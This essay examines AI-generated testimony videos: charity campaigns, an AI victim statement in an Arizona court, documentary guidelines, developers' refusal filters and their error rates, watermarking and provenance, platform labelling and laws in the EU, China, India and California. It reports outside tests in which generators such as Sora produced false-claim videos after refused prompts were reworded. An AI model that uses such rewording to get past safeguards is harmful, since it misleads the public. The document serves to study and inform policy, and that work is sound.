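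In 2023 Amnesty International's Norwegian branch marked the anniversary of Colombia's 2021 protests with AI-generated images, one of which showed police dragging away a woman wrapped in a Colombian flag. Amnesty also said it was using AI to protect people, in this case protesters who might face reprisals, and it labelled the images as AI-generated. Photojournalists objected, partly because they had taken real pictures of the protests. The stripes on the flag were also in the wrong order. Amnesty withdrew the images and said it didn't want the criticism to distract from the victims.

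The police violence was real, and Amnesty had documented it, but the woman in the flag did not exist. Amnesty could have protected real people by blurring their faces, or commissioned a drawing, which nobody would mistake for a record of a particular arrest.

Charities have also used AI to depict victims of poverty and violence. In October 2025 *The Guardian* reported that the Dutch branch of Plan International had used generated pictures of a girl with a black eye in a campaign against child marriage. It also described a United Nations video in which a generated woman from Burundi tells how men raped her during the civil war. The UN removed the video after the newspaper asked about it, and called it an improper use of AI.

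The charities have good reason not to show a real child's face. A photograph of an injured child can follow that child for life, and a family that depends on aid may not feel free to refuse a photographer. Plan International said it wanted to protect the privacy and dignity of real girls. But this doesn't justify a generated witness who describes her own rape. An actor or narrator could read a survivor's statement, and the audience would know whose words they were hearing.

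### Speaking for the dead

In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey during a confrontation at a traffic light in Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, had struggled for years to write what she would say at the sentencing, until she thought about what her brother would have said to Horcasitas. According to CBS News, the words then "poured out of her". KYMA's *Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case* (2026) reports that her husband made a video in which a likeness of Pelkey spoke them. The family played it in court in May 2025.

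At the start of the video, the figure on the screen discloses that it is a version of Pelkey recreated with AI from his picture and voice. It then forgives Horcasitas and says that the two "could have been friends" in another life. Judge Todd Lang said, "I loved that AI." He called the forgiveness genuine and added, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence." He then gave Horcasitas ten and a half years, the longest term he could impose. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven.

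The legal scholar Maura Grossman saw no major legal or ethical problem at the time, according to WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot*. Only a judge had to weigh the video, and he knew how the family had made it. *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that, on appeal, the state and the family argued that the video clearly credited Wales and was no different from others that families show at sentencings. The state also argued that the video was reliable, because Wales had been close to her brother and her script matched something he had written, which another brother had read in court.

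On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing. The judges accepted the video's genuine footage of Pelkey but objected that the rest presented what his sister imagined as if he had said it himself. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes their view that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between the family's belief and the victim's own voice. The figure in the video had also called itself "a true representation" of Pelkey. The judges wrote of this claim, "No disclaimer could cure that error." Brown's *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* (2026), a lawyer's summary of the case, also treats false attribution as the main problem.

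Lang's words support the court. He knew Wales had written the script, yet he spoke of what he had heard "him", meaning Pelkey, ask for. People in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments likewise relied on confessions they knew were fake. But Lang had also heard about Pelkey's character from people who knew him, and he acknowledged that the family had let Pelkey speak as they saw him. He may have believed in the forgiveness because of everything else he had heard that day.

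It is also unclear whether the video lengthened or shortened the sentence. The defendant got 18 months more than prosecutors had requested, even though one would expect a message of forgiveness to help him. Perhaps the video made Pelkey so likeable that his death seemed worse. The appeal judges said the video had counted, but they couldn't tell precisely how.

Wales told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she had meant to sway the judge and saw nothing wrong with that. The same judge is due to sentence Horcasitas again, and Wales is ready to read her brother's part aloud. "Chris's sentiment does not change. The delivery method will," she said. The delivery matters to a listener, though, because when Wales reads the words herself, everyone can hear that they are her belief about her brother, and she is there to answer for it. Pelkey can't vouch for or correct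 anything in the video.

### Documentary makers' rules

Documentary makers faced the question of attribution before the courts did. In 2021 Morgan Neville released *Roadrunner*, a film about the chef and writer Anthony Bourdain, who had died three years earlier. In one passage, an AI-generated version of Bourdain's voice reads an email he had written, and the film didn't tell viewers that the voice was synthetic. Neville said that people close to Bourdain had approved. Bourdain's estranged wife, Ottavia Busia, denied that she had.

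The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Archival Producers Alliance* reports that the producer Stephanie Jenkins discovered colleagues were generating false historical footage with little or no disclosure. In 2023, she and others founded the Archival Producers Alliance for people who find and license old footage for documentaries. In PBS's *Archival Producers Alliance Develops Guidelines for AI Use in Documentaries*, its founders explain that a documentary depends on viewers believing that what it presents as true is true. The Alliance had more than 300 members when it presented its final recommendations at a film festival in Camden, Maine, according to The Hollywood Reporter India's *As Documentary Producers Release Guidelines for Generative AI, a Multi-Year Initiative Begins*.

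The Alliance asks film-makers to look for original material first and to disclose what they generate, both to colleagues and to the audience, but it doesn't want a ban. Colleagues should have a record of each generated item, including the tool and the prompt. Viewers can be told through text on the screen, a distinctive frame around the generated pictures, or a credit. The guide also treats simulations of real people as a separate ethical question.

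These rules are voluntary, and they suit a film that people watch from beginning to end. MIT Open Documentary Lab's *Best Practices for Use of Generative AI in Documentaries* reproduces the Alliance's warning that generated material can "permanently muddy the historical record". This can happen, for example, when somebody posts a thirty-second clip from a documentary online and a researcher later finds it. The researcher wouldn't see a credit at the end of the film, but text on the generated images might help.

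### Account, consent and disclosure

The least troubling of these videos either convey a real person's account or are obviously fictional. A Chechen refugee whose face has been replaced is still telling his own story, and nobody thinks that a Roman with a smartphone existed. The disputes mostly concern plausible accounts that nobody gave, such as that of the UN's woman from Burundi. Disclosure can explain why a real speaker's face was changed, but when nobody gave the account, it can at best stop viewers from taking the video for evidence. The Pelkey case suggests that even a judge may not keep such an account separate from evidence.

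Consent is a separate matter. Bourdain wrote the words in *Roadrunner* but never agreed to an imitation of his voice, whereas Jaime helped recreate theirs. Relatives can give permission on behalf of the dead, but they may disagree, and the Nazis also murdered the relatives of many Auschwitz victims. A clip of an invented person needs no one's consent, but it can still demean the group that person seems to belong to.

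A clip can disclose that it is AI-generated, but people need more than the clip to judge the testimony in it. If a frightened woman tells the camera that soldiers burned her village, viewers can't see whether her face hides a real witness, whether that witness agreed to the film, or whether anyone said those words. To find out, they have to know who made the video and be able to ask.

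## Developers' rules, tests of the generators, and labelling

When somebody asks a video generator for a soldier's tearful selfie message, the developer can refuse the request, or make the video and mark it so that viewers can find out where it came from. Developers publish rules on what they refuse, and outsiders have tested how those rules work in practice. Marking also depends on the platforms where clips spread, which have to keep and show the marks.

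### What the written rules forbid

Most of the rules concern who appears in a video and what happens in it. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), which accompanied the first public version of Sora, comes closest to mentioning format. It describes filters against election videos that show fraudulent, unethical or illegal activity, and tests meant to flag "style or filter techniques" that could make such videos misleading. OpenAI doesn't list the techniques. A grainy security-camera look could be one of them, but the tests would not cover it in a video unrelated to an election, such as one of an ordinary arrest.

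In a test on about 500 synthetic prompts, the election filter caught 98% of the deceptive requests (its recall), and 89% of the requests it flagged were deceptive (its precision). Precision depends heavily on how common deceptive requests are. If half of the test prompts were deceptive, the filter wrongly flagged about 12% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates, if 100 out of 10,000 real election requests were deceptive, the filter would stop 98 deceptive requests and about 1,200 harmless ones.

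OpenAI also said it would not try to block everything that could mislead, because it thought preventing every problem that depends on context was neither practical nor advisable. For example, a protest scene may belong in a film, but it can become disinformation if a user posts it as a current event.

One of OpenAI's rules did depend on visual style. The company rejected uploaded pictures of realistic children but meant to allow cartoons and sketches of children, as long as the content wasn't sexual. In a test of nearly 5,000 images, the software missed only 34 of 1,589 realistic children, but it also flagged 323 of the 1,050 fictitious ones, which it would have wrongly blocked. So a developer can treat a realistic picture differently from a drawing of the same thing, though this filter often made mistakes with fictitious children.

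OpenAI's restrictions for Sora 2 focused on depictions of real people. At launch the service blocked public figures and anyone else who had not agreed to appear through a feature called cameo. It accepted no uploaded videos and applied stricter limits to content involving minors. The usage policies prohibited misleading others "through impersonation, scams, or fraud". OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers, the programs that separate permitted from forbidden content, can't easily detect deception that depends on context, and hoped that marking videos would help where classifiers fell short. The system card has no rule about format. A request for a selfie message from an invented nurse would not have broken the likeness rules either, so it could have been refused only for its subject or wording.

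Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* covers deception in more detail, but its rules depend on the user's purpose. Users may not impersonate a living or dead person without disclosure "in order to deceive", or make misleading claims about elections or harmful health practices for that purpose. They also may not claim that a human alone created generated content. That wording suits an essay better than a fake security recording, which appears to come from an unattended camera. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic work, but it usually can't tell from a prompt whether a user is making a documentary or trying to deceive people.

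The automatic filters use simpler categories. Google Cloud, which sells businesses access to Google's Veo video model, publishes the codes that customers see when a filter blocks a request. The categories include children, celebrities, violence, hate, sexual content, vulgarity and third-party material. There is no separate code for deception or for any video format, such as bodycam footage. Customers can get permission to generate videos of children or celebrities, so those two limits vary by customer.

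Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* gives the example of a user who innocently asks for "a video of a civil conflict", and counts it as a failure if the model produces extreme violence or gore. By that standard, a bloodless scene of soldiers forcing villagers onto lorries would pass, even if it looked like a bystander's recording. The example concerns only innocent requests, so it doesn't show that Google ignored deliberate fakes.

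The safety section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) doesn't mention format either. It describes production filters and hidden marks, and says speech editing was still restricted. According to Google, only an avatar's owner can use it. These limits protect real people but don't address videos of invented ones.

The best-known restrictions on the other leading models also concern likeness, sex or politics. In February 2026, ByteDance suspended a feature of Seedance 2.0 that could produce a person's voice from a photograph of their face, and it later restricted the use of real faces in uploads. TechCrunch found in 2024 that Kling returned an error when asked for the Tiananmen Square protests or for Xi Jinping walking down a street. Kling's restriction covers subjects that worry the Chinese government, which do not include a vlog by an invented Ukrainian deserter. In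 January 2026, X restricted edits that put real people in revealing clothes, after users had made sexualised pictures of real women with Grok.

### Checks before and after generation

Developers usually check a request several times. Software first checks the prompt and refuses it if it seems to break the rules. It then checks any picture or video the user has uploaded. If the request passes, the model makes the clip, which is checked before the user sees it. The company can also review an account's activity over time and suspend the account.

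Checking a finished video is hard because the software has to follow both picture and sound. The first Sora's filters looked at one or two frames of each second. For Sora 2, OpenAI also checked a transcript of the sound and a written description of the scene. The transcript matters most for vlogs and selfie messages, where the frames show only somebody talking and anything false or hateful will be in the words.

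Checking an account's requests together can reveal signs of misuse that no single request shows. A screenwriter might want one clip of a weeping soldier in a truck, but is less likely to want dozens with different faces and the same complaint. OpenAI used user reports, software and human reviewers to look for such patterns on Sora, and could remove videos or penalise the user.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) reports how many forbidden images each safety check would have stopped. It covers still pictures, but the checks run in much the same order as for video. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images and switched to an AI grader to judge the results. The product has an instant mode and a thinking mode, which reasons about the request before making a picture.

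| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

A second check is useful only if it catches what the first misses. If the two checks had failed independently in instant mode, both would have missed about 2.9% of the violating images (12.7% × 22.8%). Both actually missed 3.9%, so their mistakes overlapped only a little more than chance would produce. Thinking mode made far fewer forbidden images, because OpenAI had trained it to turn a bad request into an acceptable picture, but the checks missed a larger share of those it did make.

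OpenAI's headline result is that about 99% of the images in each mode were safe. That figure includes the many images that never broke a rule. It also depends on the rules, so a realistic picture of an event that never happened counts as safe if no policy forbids it.

OpenAI reports that in tests with thousands of hostile prompts, Sora 2's checks blocked between 95% and 99.7% of unsafe videos, depending on the category, and let through between about 95% and 99% of harmless ones. The tests covered sexual content, self-harm, violence, forbidden political persuasion, and extremism or hate, but not invented news events.

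### Twenty false claims put to Sora

Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) tested Sora 2 for NewsGuard two weeks after its launch, using false claims then spreading online (*OpenAI's Sora*). They took the 20 most recent claims from NewsGuard's database, after leaving out six about named public officials, and typed each in as a plain statement. When Sora refused, they tried up to two other wordings. Sora made videos for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 at the first attempt.

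The well-known 80% figure applies to a selected set of claims. NewsGuard left out six other claims because Sora's policy was to refuse public figures. If it had included them and Sora had refused them all, the rate would have been 16 out of 26, or 62%. Twenty claims is also a small sample, and the 55% rate after one attempt is a better guide to what a casual user would get than the rate after three.

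This result is compatible with OpenAI's much better figures, since few of the claims fell into a category that OpenAI had tested. For example, a video of a Coca-Cola spokesperson announcing that the company won't sponsor the Super Bowl is neither violent nor hateful. The election videos are harder to explain. Sora made clips for all three claims of fraud in Moldova's election, including one of an official destroying ballots, the kind of scene that the first Sora's filter was supposed to stop. OpenAI gave no figure for such a filter in Sora 2, so it may have dropped the filter, or the filter may have failed.

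Sora refused to make videos of four claims. Two were medical, about Tylenol and COVID-19 vaccines. The other two were that the National Guard pepper-sprayed left-wing protesters and that Israel arranged an attack on a British synagogue. NewsGuard could not work out why Sora refused these claims and not others. Sora may have refused the protester claim because it involved violence, but it did make a clip of immigration officers detaining a toddler.

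Most of the videos were news broadcasts rather than testimonials, with an anchor reading the false claim. Others showed the event as a bystander might have filmed it. Rubinson and Chomnalez don't give refusal rates for the two kinds. Those rates would have shown little about the effect of format, because the first prompts named no format and some of the later ones did, so the effect would be mixed with that of asking again.

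### Other tests of the generators

In an earlier NewsGuard test of image generators, also with 20 false claims, Grok produced 16 misleading pictures, Midjourney nine and OpenAI's DALL-E two. OpenAI's Sora did as badly in 2025 as Grok had in that test, although DALL-E had refused the most. The claims and the number of attempts may have differed between the tests, so the figures don't measure a decline in OpenAI's standards.

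The ranking was different when generators were asked to depict named people. The Tow Center, a journalism research institute at Columbia University, asked six image and video generators to show fifteen well-known people at a protest. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Grok allowed almost anything and Sora was highly restricted. ChatGPT's image generator allowed about half of the people, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and every candidate for mayor of New York. Sora was thus strict about likenesses even though it was lax about invented events.

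Google's Veo 3 blocked some prompts because of their subject. A TIME report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, which collects accounts of harm from AI, found that the model blocked many prompts about migrants or violence. It also refused to generate footage of a fictional hurricane, on safety grounds. That refusal would make sense if the worry was that a fake storm could affect whether people evacuate, but a film-maker would find it baffling. TIME's reporters didn't compare formats, so their tests don't show whether Veo 3 would have generated a cartoon hurricane.

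Many hateful clips did get through. Richards (2025), in *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop*, collected examples from TikTok for Media Matters, an American group that monitors conservative media and online hate. They had apparently been made with Veo 3, which was then about six weeks old. Some carried a Veo label, others had hashtags or obvious errors that pointed to AI, and none had a shot longer than the model's eight-second limit. In one clip, with a million views, a man vlogs his day in a Nazi concentration camp and jokes about the smoke and the pile of shoes. In another, invented migrants introduce themselves to the camera and say in Spanish that they don't want to work.

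The report collects only clips that weren't blocked, so it can't show how many similar requests Veo refused or how easily the makers got what they wanted. But the concentration camp clip shows why these formats are a concern even when viewers aren't fooled. No viewer could think that a prisoner had filmed it, but the vlog format makes the mockery worse because a victim appears to tell the jokes. Google Cloud's filters have a category for hate, but the man, chimney and shoes in the clip could each also appear in a serious film. Richards argues that hateful messages don't have to look real to do harm, and compares the clips to the racist cartoons of earlier times.

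The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, ran the most recent tests between February and August 2026 to see whether popular AI tools would make false election content. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that all of them did. The results included a person stuffing a drop box with ballots, a raid on a voter registration drive, and a government memo about millions of ineligible voters. The researchers also asked six chatbots to endorse false claims about elections in writing, and all six declined, which suggests that developers had taken more care over text.

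In some cases the software altered the requested scene instead of refusing to make it. When asked to show someone tampering with mail ballots, the video company Runway's tool replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. The researchers found this substitution easy to reverse, and Ahmed thinks an outright refusal may sometimes be better.

Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, reran the tests on six image generators that October and found real improvement only at OpenAI. ChatGPT had occasionally produced realistic pictures for prompts about election fraud, but now it produced cartoons. Meta's tool made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text.

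The cartoons are the clearest example so far of a developer changing the form of a picture because of its subject. A user who wants to illustrate an article about election myths still gets an image, and nobody will mistake it for a photograph. But the developer's rule covers only pictures, and only this one subject. In the same month, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that OpenAI's new image generator made pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. A rule about ballot fraud probably doesn't cover an embarrassing scene with a candidate, which would explain how both tests' results could be correct.

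None of these tests compared requests for the same event in several formats. To find out whether refusals depend on format, a tester would have to submit each claim once in each format, such as a news report, a bodycam clip, a selfie message and a cartoon, with otherwise identical wording. Twenty claims would be too few, because detecting a fall from 80% to 60% in the share of requests that succeed would take about 80 claims per format, with the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of finding the difference. Such a test would still be much easier to run than an experiment on viewers, since no one has to be deceived.

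### What a mark can prove

The simplest way to show viewers where a generated clip came from is a visible watermark. Sora videos downloaded from OpenAI's site or app carried a moving logo, but only viewers who knew the name would understand it, as a test described below illustrates. OpenAI had let paying users of the first Sora download clips without a logo because artists complained that it got in the way of their work.

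A hidden watermark such as Google's SynthID is a slight pattern in the picture or sound that people don't notice but software can detect. Google designed SynthID to survive ordinary changes such as cropping. A match from Google's detector is strong evidence that a Google tool made or edited the clip, but it doesn't show how much of the clip is artificial, since a real video edited with the tool gets the mark too. According to Google DeepMind, clips from Omni in the Gemini app, Flow and YouTube carry both SynthID and C2PA data, and people can check them in the Gemini app.

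C2PA is an industry standard for provenance data, named after the coalition that maintains it. The camera or generator attaches a record of how it made the file. The record includes a hash, a short code calculated from the content that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the content. The maker signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the maker's public certificate and recalculate the hash to see whether the content has changed.

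A valid C2PA record proves that the holder of the key signed that statement about that file, but not that the scene was genuine. For example, a camera with C2PA could have correctly certified that it recorded Klevberg's film of the Syrian boy, even though the scene was staged.

A mark is much stronger evidence that a clip is AI-generated than a missing mark is that it's genuine. The generator may never have added one, or the mark may have been lost when people copied the clip. Developers of open-weight models can't ensure that the models' output is marked. Most genuine phone videos have no provenance data either, so its absence doesn't suggest that a video is fake.

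An invented example shows how little a viewer learns from not seeing a logo. Suppose that half of the clips in a feed are generated, that 40% of those still have a visible mark, and that no real clip does. The chance that an unmarked clip is generated is then

(0.50 × 0.60) / (0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 1.00) = 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375

The viewer should move from 50% to about 38%, and certainly shouldn't conclude that the clip is real.

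Asking a chatbot is not a reliable way to identify generated video. In *AI Fools Itself*, a test for NewsGuard, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) showed Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 20 Sora videos of false claims, with and without the Sora logo. For each video, they asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated". Without the logo, Grok failed to identify the video as generated in 95% of the tests, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 78%. Refusals counted as failures because they don't help a worried viewer, so these rates slightly overstate how often the chatbots misjudged the videos.

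When the clips carried the logo, Gemini never failed, ChatGPT failed in 7.5% of the tests and Grok failed in 30%. Grok attributed one clip to "Sora News", a broadcaster that doesn't exist. Anyone who has never heard of Sora could make the same mistake.

ChatGPT could not recognise videos from OpenAI's own generator. OpenAI could trace them with internal search tools that compared a clip with the company's records, but the public couldn't use those tools. Google had opened its check to users. In five trials, Gemini recognised every picture from Google's image generator, although Chomnalez and Marchl had used copies without the visible mark. A Google spokesman said that the company offered verification only for its own content. A viewer with a clip of unknown origin would therefore have to try one company's detector after another, and negative results from all of them would not rule out generators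 that have no detector.

Visible marks can also disappear because the developer stops adding them. Ahmed found in October that Gemini's images no longer carried the visible mark they had in the spring. The hidden mark may have remained, but it helps only people who suspect an image is AI-generated and know where to check.

### What platforms do with the marks

Most viewers see these clips on a platform, which could read the hidden data and display a label. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video containing C2PA data to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and only in a description they had to open. One clip isn't enough to measure how often platforms label such videos, but this one should have been easy, because the data followed the industry's own standard and several of the platforms had promised to use it.

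In a larger audit that year, Indicator posted 516 pieces of generated content on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and only about 30% got the right label. The content came from many generators, some of which attach less data than others, so the developers are partly responsible for the failure. At this rate, a viewer who treats unlabelled posts as real will often be wrong. Even when a label appears, the video can still influence viewers, as the experiments with warnings showed.

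The two tests are about a year old, and California's AI Transparency Act has since taken effect. It requires large developers to attach provenance data to the images they generate and to offer the public a free detection tool. The Brennan Center tested chatbots again after the act took effect, and Ahmed reports that they still failed to spot generated images. The companies were not necessarily breaking the law, since the required tool need not be the chatbot, but people who ask the chatbot will keep getting wrong answers.

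### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide a generator to mark its output so that software can detect it, as far as that is technically possible. Those who use a generator to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The article began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amendment that summer gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December to start marking output, so both duties now apply. Free and open-source systems are not exempt.

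The duty to disclose has two gaps that matter for invented testimony. It doesn't bind people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, which leaves out many who post a clip for fun. The act also defines a deepfake as something that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. A fake bodycam clip set on a real London street clearly meets that definition. A video of an invented nurse in an unnamed hospital arguably doesn't, because it resembles no particular person or place, although a court might decide that a hospital ward is close enough to an existing kind of place. The marking duty avoids this second gap because it covers generated video of any kind.

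Makers of "evidently" artistic, satirical or fictional works must still disclose the generated content, but they may do it in a way that doesn't spoil the work, such as a credit in a film. The parody of an ICE agent deporting his mother may not count as "evidently" satirical, because only its caption made the joke plain.

A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. In its first draft, which the European Commission published in December 2025, experts asked providers to combine several kinds of mark, such as signed data and a hidden watermark, because no single kind is reliable enough. They also proposed a common icon for deepfakes, so that viewers wouldn't need to know the names and logos of individual generators.

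China's rules, in force since 1 September 2025, require a generated video to carry a visible label at the start and near the player, and data inside the file that identifies the service that made it. Platforms must check for that data and label the post as generated if they find it. If they don't find it but the user declares the content to be AI-generated, they label it as possibly generated. If they find neither the data nor a declaration but detect traces of generation, they label it as suspected. A service may supply a clip without the visible label if the user asks, but the user then becomes responsible for labelling it, and the service must keep a record for at least six months.

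The three levels show viewers how sure the platform is, which a single "AI" label does not, but they could also cast doubt on genuine footage. The detector that misclassified real videos with camera faults as fake would presumably label a frightened bystander's clip "suspected" when it was most important for people to believe it.

India amended its rules for online platforms in February 2026. Services that make synthetic content must label it prominently and embed permanent data that helps to trace it. Large platforms must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and take technical steps to check the answer. The definition covers material that appears real and shows a person or event that people are likely to take for "a natural person or real-world event". The invented nurse is clearly covered, because the test is how she looks to viewers and she doesn't have to resemble an actual person.

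## Should developers treat these requests differently?

European and Chinese marking rules apply to both a generated video of a massacre survivor and a generated cooking video. A developer could also give special handling to requests that combine a testimonial format with a sensitive subject, even if neither would need it alone. A vlog about baking bread and an animated film about a massacre would go through the usual checks. A survivor's selfie message about the massacre would get extra handling, perhaps a mark in the picture, a question to the user or a refusal. Existing rules on violence, hate and real people's likenesses would still apply to all three.

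The combination of format and subject matters because their effects multiply. Suppose 30 out of 100 viewers believe a false claim in a plain format and 40 believe it in a selfie message. Each believer adds 1 unit of harm if the claim is that a café has run out of milk, and 100 units if it is that a hospital has run out of oxygen. The selfie format then adds 10 units of harm in the first case and 1,000 in the second. The proposal therefore depends on the format making some difference to belief, but that difference doesn't have to be larger for serious subjects. Nobody has yet measured it for generated video.

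### The case for special handling

A generated selfie message implies that the person on the screen exists and is filming, so it misrepresents where it came from even if the person who requested it writes nothing false. An animation of the same story doesn't imply this.

In a cinema this does little harm, since most of the audience came to see a film. But neither the developer nor the user knows who will watch a clip that goes online, or whether it will still have its caption. Gregory, who directs WITNESS, a human rights organisation whose experts investigate suspected fakes, gives an example in *Sora is here. The window to save visual truth is closing*. In the clip he describes, a fictional protester tells the camera about committing an act of violence. People who shared it believed it was real, although it had AI labels. He doesn't say how many people were fooled or how prominent the labels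 were, so a clearer label might have worked better.

Only the user and the developer see the request. A platform receives a finished clip and has to work out whether a model generated it. The developer already knows that one did, and may also have a prompt that names the battle, the uniform and the supposed speaker. WITNESS's *Synthetic Media, Generative AI and Deepfakes* (2023) warns against "spot with your eyes" advice that leaves all the responsibility with viewers. The detection experiments support this warning, since people missed many fakes even when they were looking for them.

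A prompt rarely reveals what the user intends, so the developer has to treat a screenwriter and a propagandist alike unless it knows more about them.

### Objections and replies

Satirists, teachers and campaigners use testimonial formats because viewers recognise them. Someone who wants to mock immigration raids may ask for the very combination the proposal singles out. This is a good reason not to refuse every such request, but a much weaker reason to oppose a small mark in the picture, because most jokes would still work with one. Campaigners may even benefit if developers steer them towards another style. For example, a group that can't film inside a prison could use a drawn reconstruction to show what former prisoners describe, without making its real footage easier to dismiss.

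The word "sensitive" causes more trouble because it covers a large part of politics, and a company may be tempted to interpret it to suit the government it depends on. Kling's refusal to show the Tiananmen Square protests, for example, protects a government from embarrassment rather than protecting the public from deception. A developer can reduce the danger by publishing its list of sensitive subjects and treating clips on every side the same way. If a generated clip of an officer beating a prisoner gets a mark, a clip of an officer catching a thief should get one too. These steps would make bias easier to notice, but whoever writes the list would still decide which subjects count as sensitive.

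Deceivers can also avoid a refusal by using an open-weight model, though documented cases suggest that many didn't. Many of the crying-soldier clips from autumn 2025 carried the Sora logo, so their makers had used a service with rules and a visible mark. Open models have improved since then. A state propaganda agency will probably switch, while someone who makes clips for a few dollars of advertising income may not. Legitimate users can switch too, so a refusal does less harm to them as well as less to stop deceivers.

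The strongest objection to the current proposal concerns polished fakes. Most of the videos NewsGuard obtained from Sora showed a newsreader, and nobody has shown that a fake witness is more convincing than a fake newsreader. One reply is that a broadcaster can deny a fake bulletin, whereas nobody can do the same for a video of an invented nurse. That makes the nurse video harder to disprove, but not necessarily more harmful.

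If fake bulletins do as much harm as fake testimony, developers should extend the special handling to every video on a sensitive subject that looks like a real recording, whether or not it is presented as testimony. OpenAI already seems to apply a rule of this kind when it switches to cartoons for pictures of election fraud.

### What campaigners have asked for

*Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025), a letter from the American consumer group Public Citizen to OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, went well beyond special handling and called for Sora 2 to be taken off every public service until OpenAI had agreed firm limits with lawyers, civil rights organisations and democracy advocates. Its reasons included videos of living people who hadn't consented, videos of dead celebrities, fetish videos of women who had lent their likenesses to the app,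 and NewsGuard's test. Public Citizen granted that Sora made fun videos with "some social utility" but thought the damage to visual evidence far greater. OpenAI didn't immediately respond to a request for comment from Fortune (2025).

Public Citizen didn't estimate how much deception a withdrawal would prevent. The Sora app's closure gives a rough idea, since it closed in April 2026 and generated clips of London police were spreading that August. Interviewed for *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026), Gregory was angry that companies seem to change course for business reasons and not because of harm, and said that the consequences "will reverberate even if the app is gone". Withdrawing one model can't achieve much when several companies offer similar ones, but Sora's closure doesn't show what would happen if every company adopted the same rule.

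In his own essay, Gregory asks for lasting watermarks, both visible and hidden, and for provenance data that shows which parts of a video came from AI and which from people. He also wants detection tools that work on footage from countries such as Sudan and Myanmar, and stronger rights over one's likeness that still protect satire and parody. He doesn't ask developers to refuse testimonial formats.

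But his worry about cumulative harm goes further than the proposal. He thinks every fabricated bodycam clip and synthetic security recording reduces trust in video, even when the clip is mundane or funny. He asks companies to explain how they think about this collective harm in a list of steps reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Generative AI companies respond to allegations of prioritising profits*. If he is right, developers have some reason to mark even bodycam comedies about lost dogs, and the format alone would justify special handling.

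As evidence, Gregory says that in a third of WITNESS's recent cases somebody had dismissed real content as AI-generated. People bring the organisation footage that is already in dispute, so the share among all videos must be far lower. Even so, the liar's dividend is a practical problem for human rights groups, and some have asked WITNESS to confirm in advance that their evidence of atrocities is genuine. But if Harris is right that fakes make real videos less credible only when the two are similar, comedies about lost dogs do little to discredit footage of police shootings.

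The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of technology companies, media organisations and campaigners, takes a similar approach to Gregory's. Its Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media framework, cited in WITNESS (2023), relies mainly on consent and disclosure, and divides responsibility among the people who build the tools, make the content and distribute it. A developer following the framework would have a reason to mark a fictional survivor's message, but not necessarily to refuse to generate it.

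Free-speech groups are more worried about what a rule would suppress. *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) opposes AB 2655, a California law that required large platforms to remove deceptive videos of politicians around elections. The two groups argue that no evidence shows deepfakes have had a meaningful effect on American elections, and that people should answer false speech with true speech. They add that a generated video can be substantially true, as when a candidate appears to speak words that the candidate wrote. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026) filed a brief on the same side, although reporters have a lot to lose if people stop trusting footage.

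The case for answering false speech with true speech is weaker when the speaker doesn't exist. FIRE and TechFreedom support that case by quoting a ruling that public figures "have a more realistic opportunity to counteract false statements". A candidate can hold a press conference, but real nurses who might answer an invented one usually have no such audience. A hospital could deny the invented nurse's story, but viewers who believe her will expect a denial. The two groups object that the law applied for 120 days before an election, when there is still time to reply, but they accept that replying is harder just before a vote. By that reasoning, a short restriction on clips about an unfolding event is easier to defend than a permanent one.

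### What the courts said about California's laws

Another California law, AB 2839, came close to the proposal by combining a realistic appearance with a sensitive subject. It covered digitally created or altered media that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record" and was likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election. Its challengers included Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, and The Babylon Bee, a satirical website.

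In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that California's election deepfake law violated the First Amendment. He accepted that deepfakes can influence voters and that the state had a compelling interest in regulating them, but held that it had to use the least restrictive means. The state could, for example, have limited the law to false statements about when, where and how to vote, or allowed only candidates who had been harmed to sue, instead of anyone who received a video.

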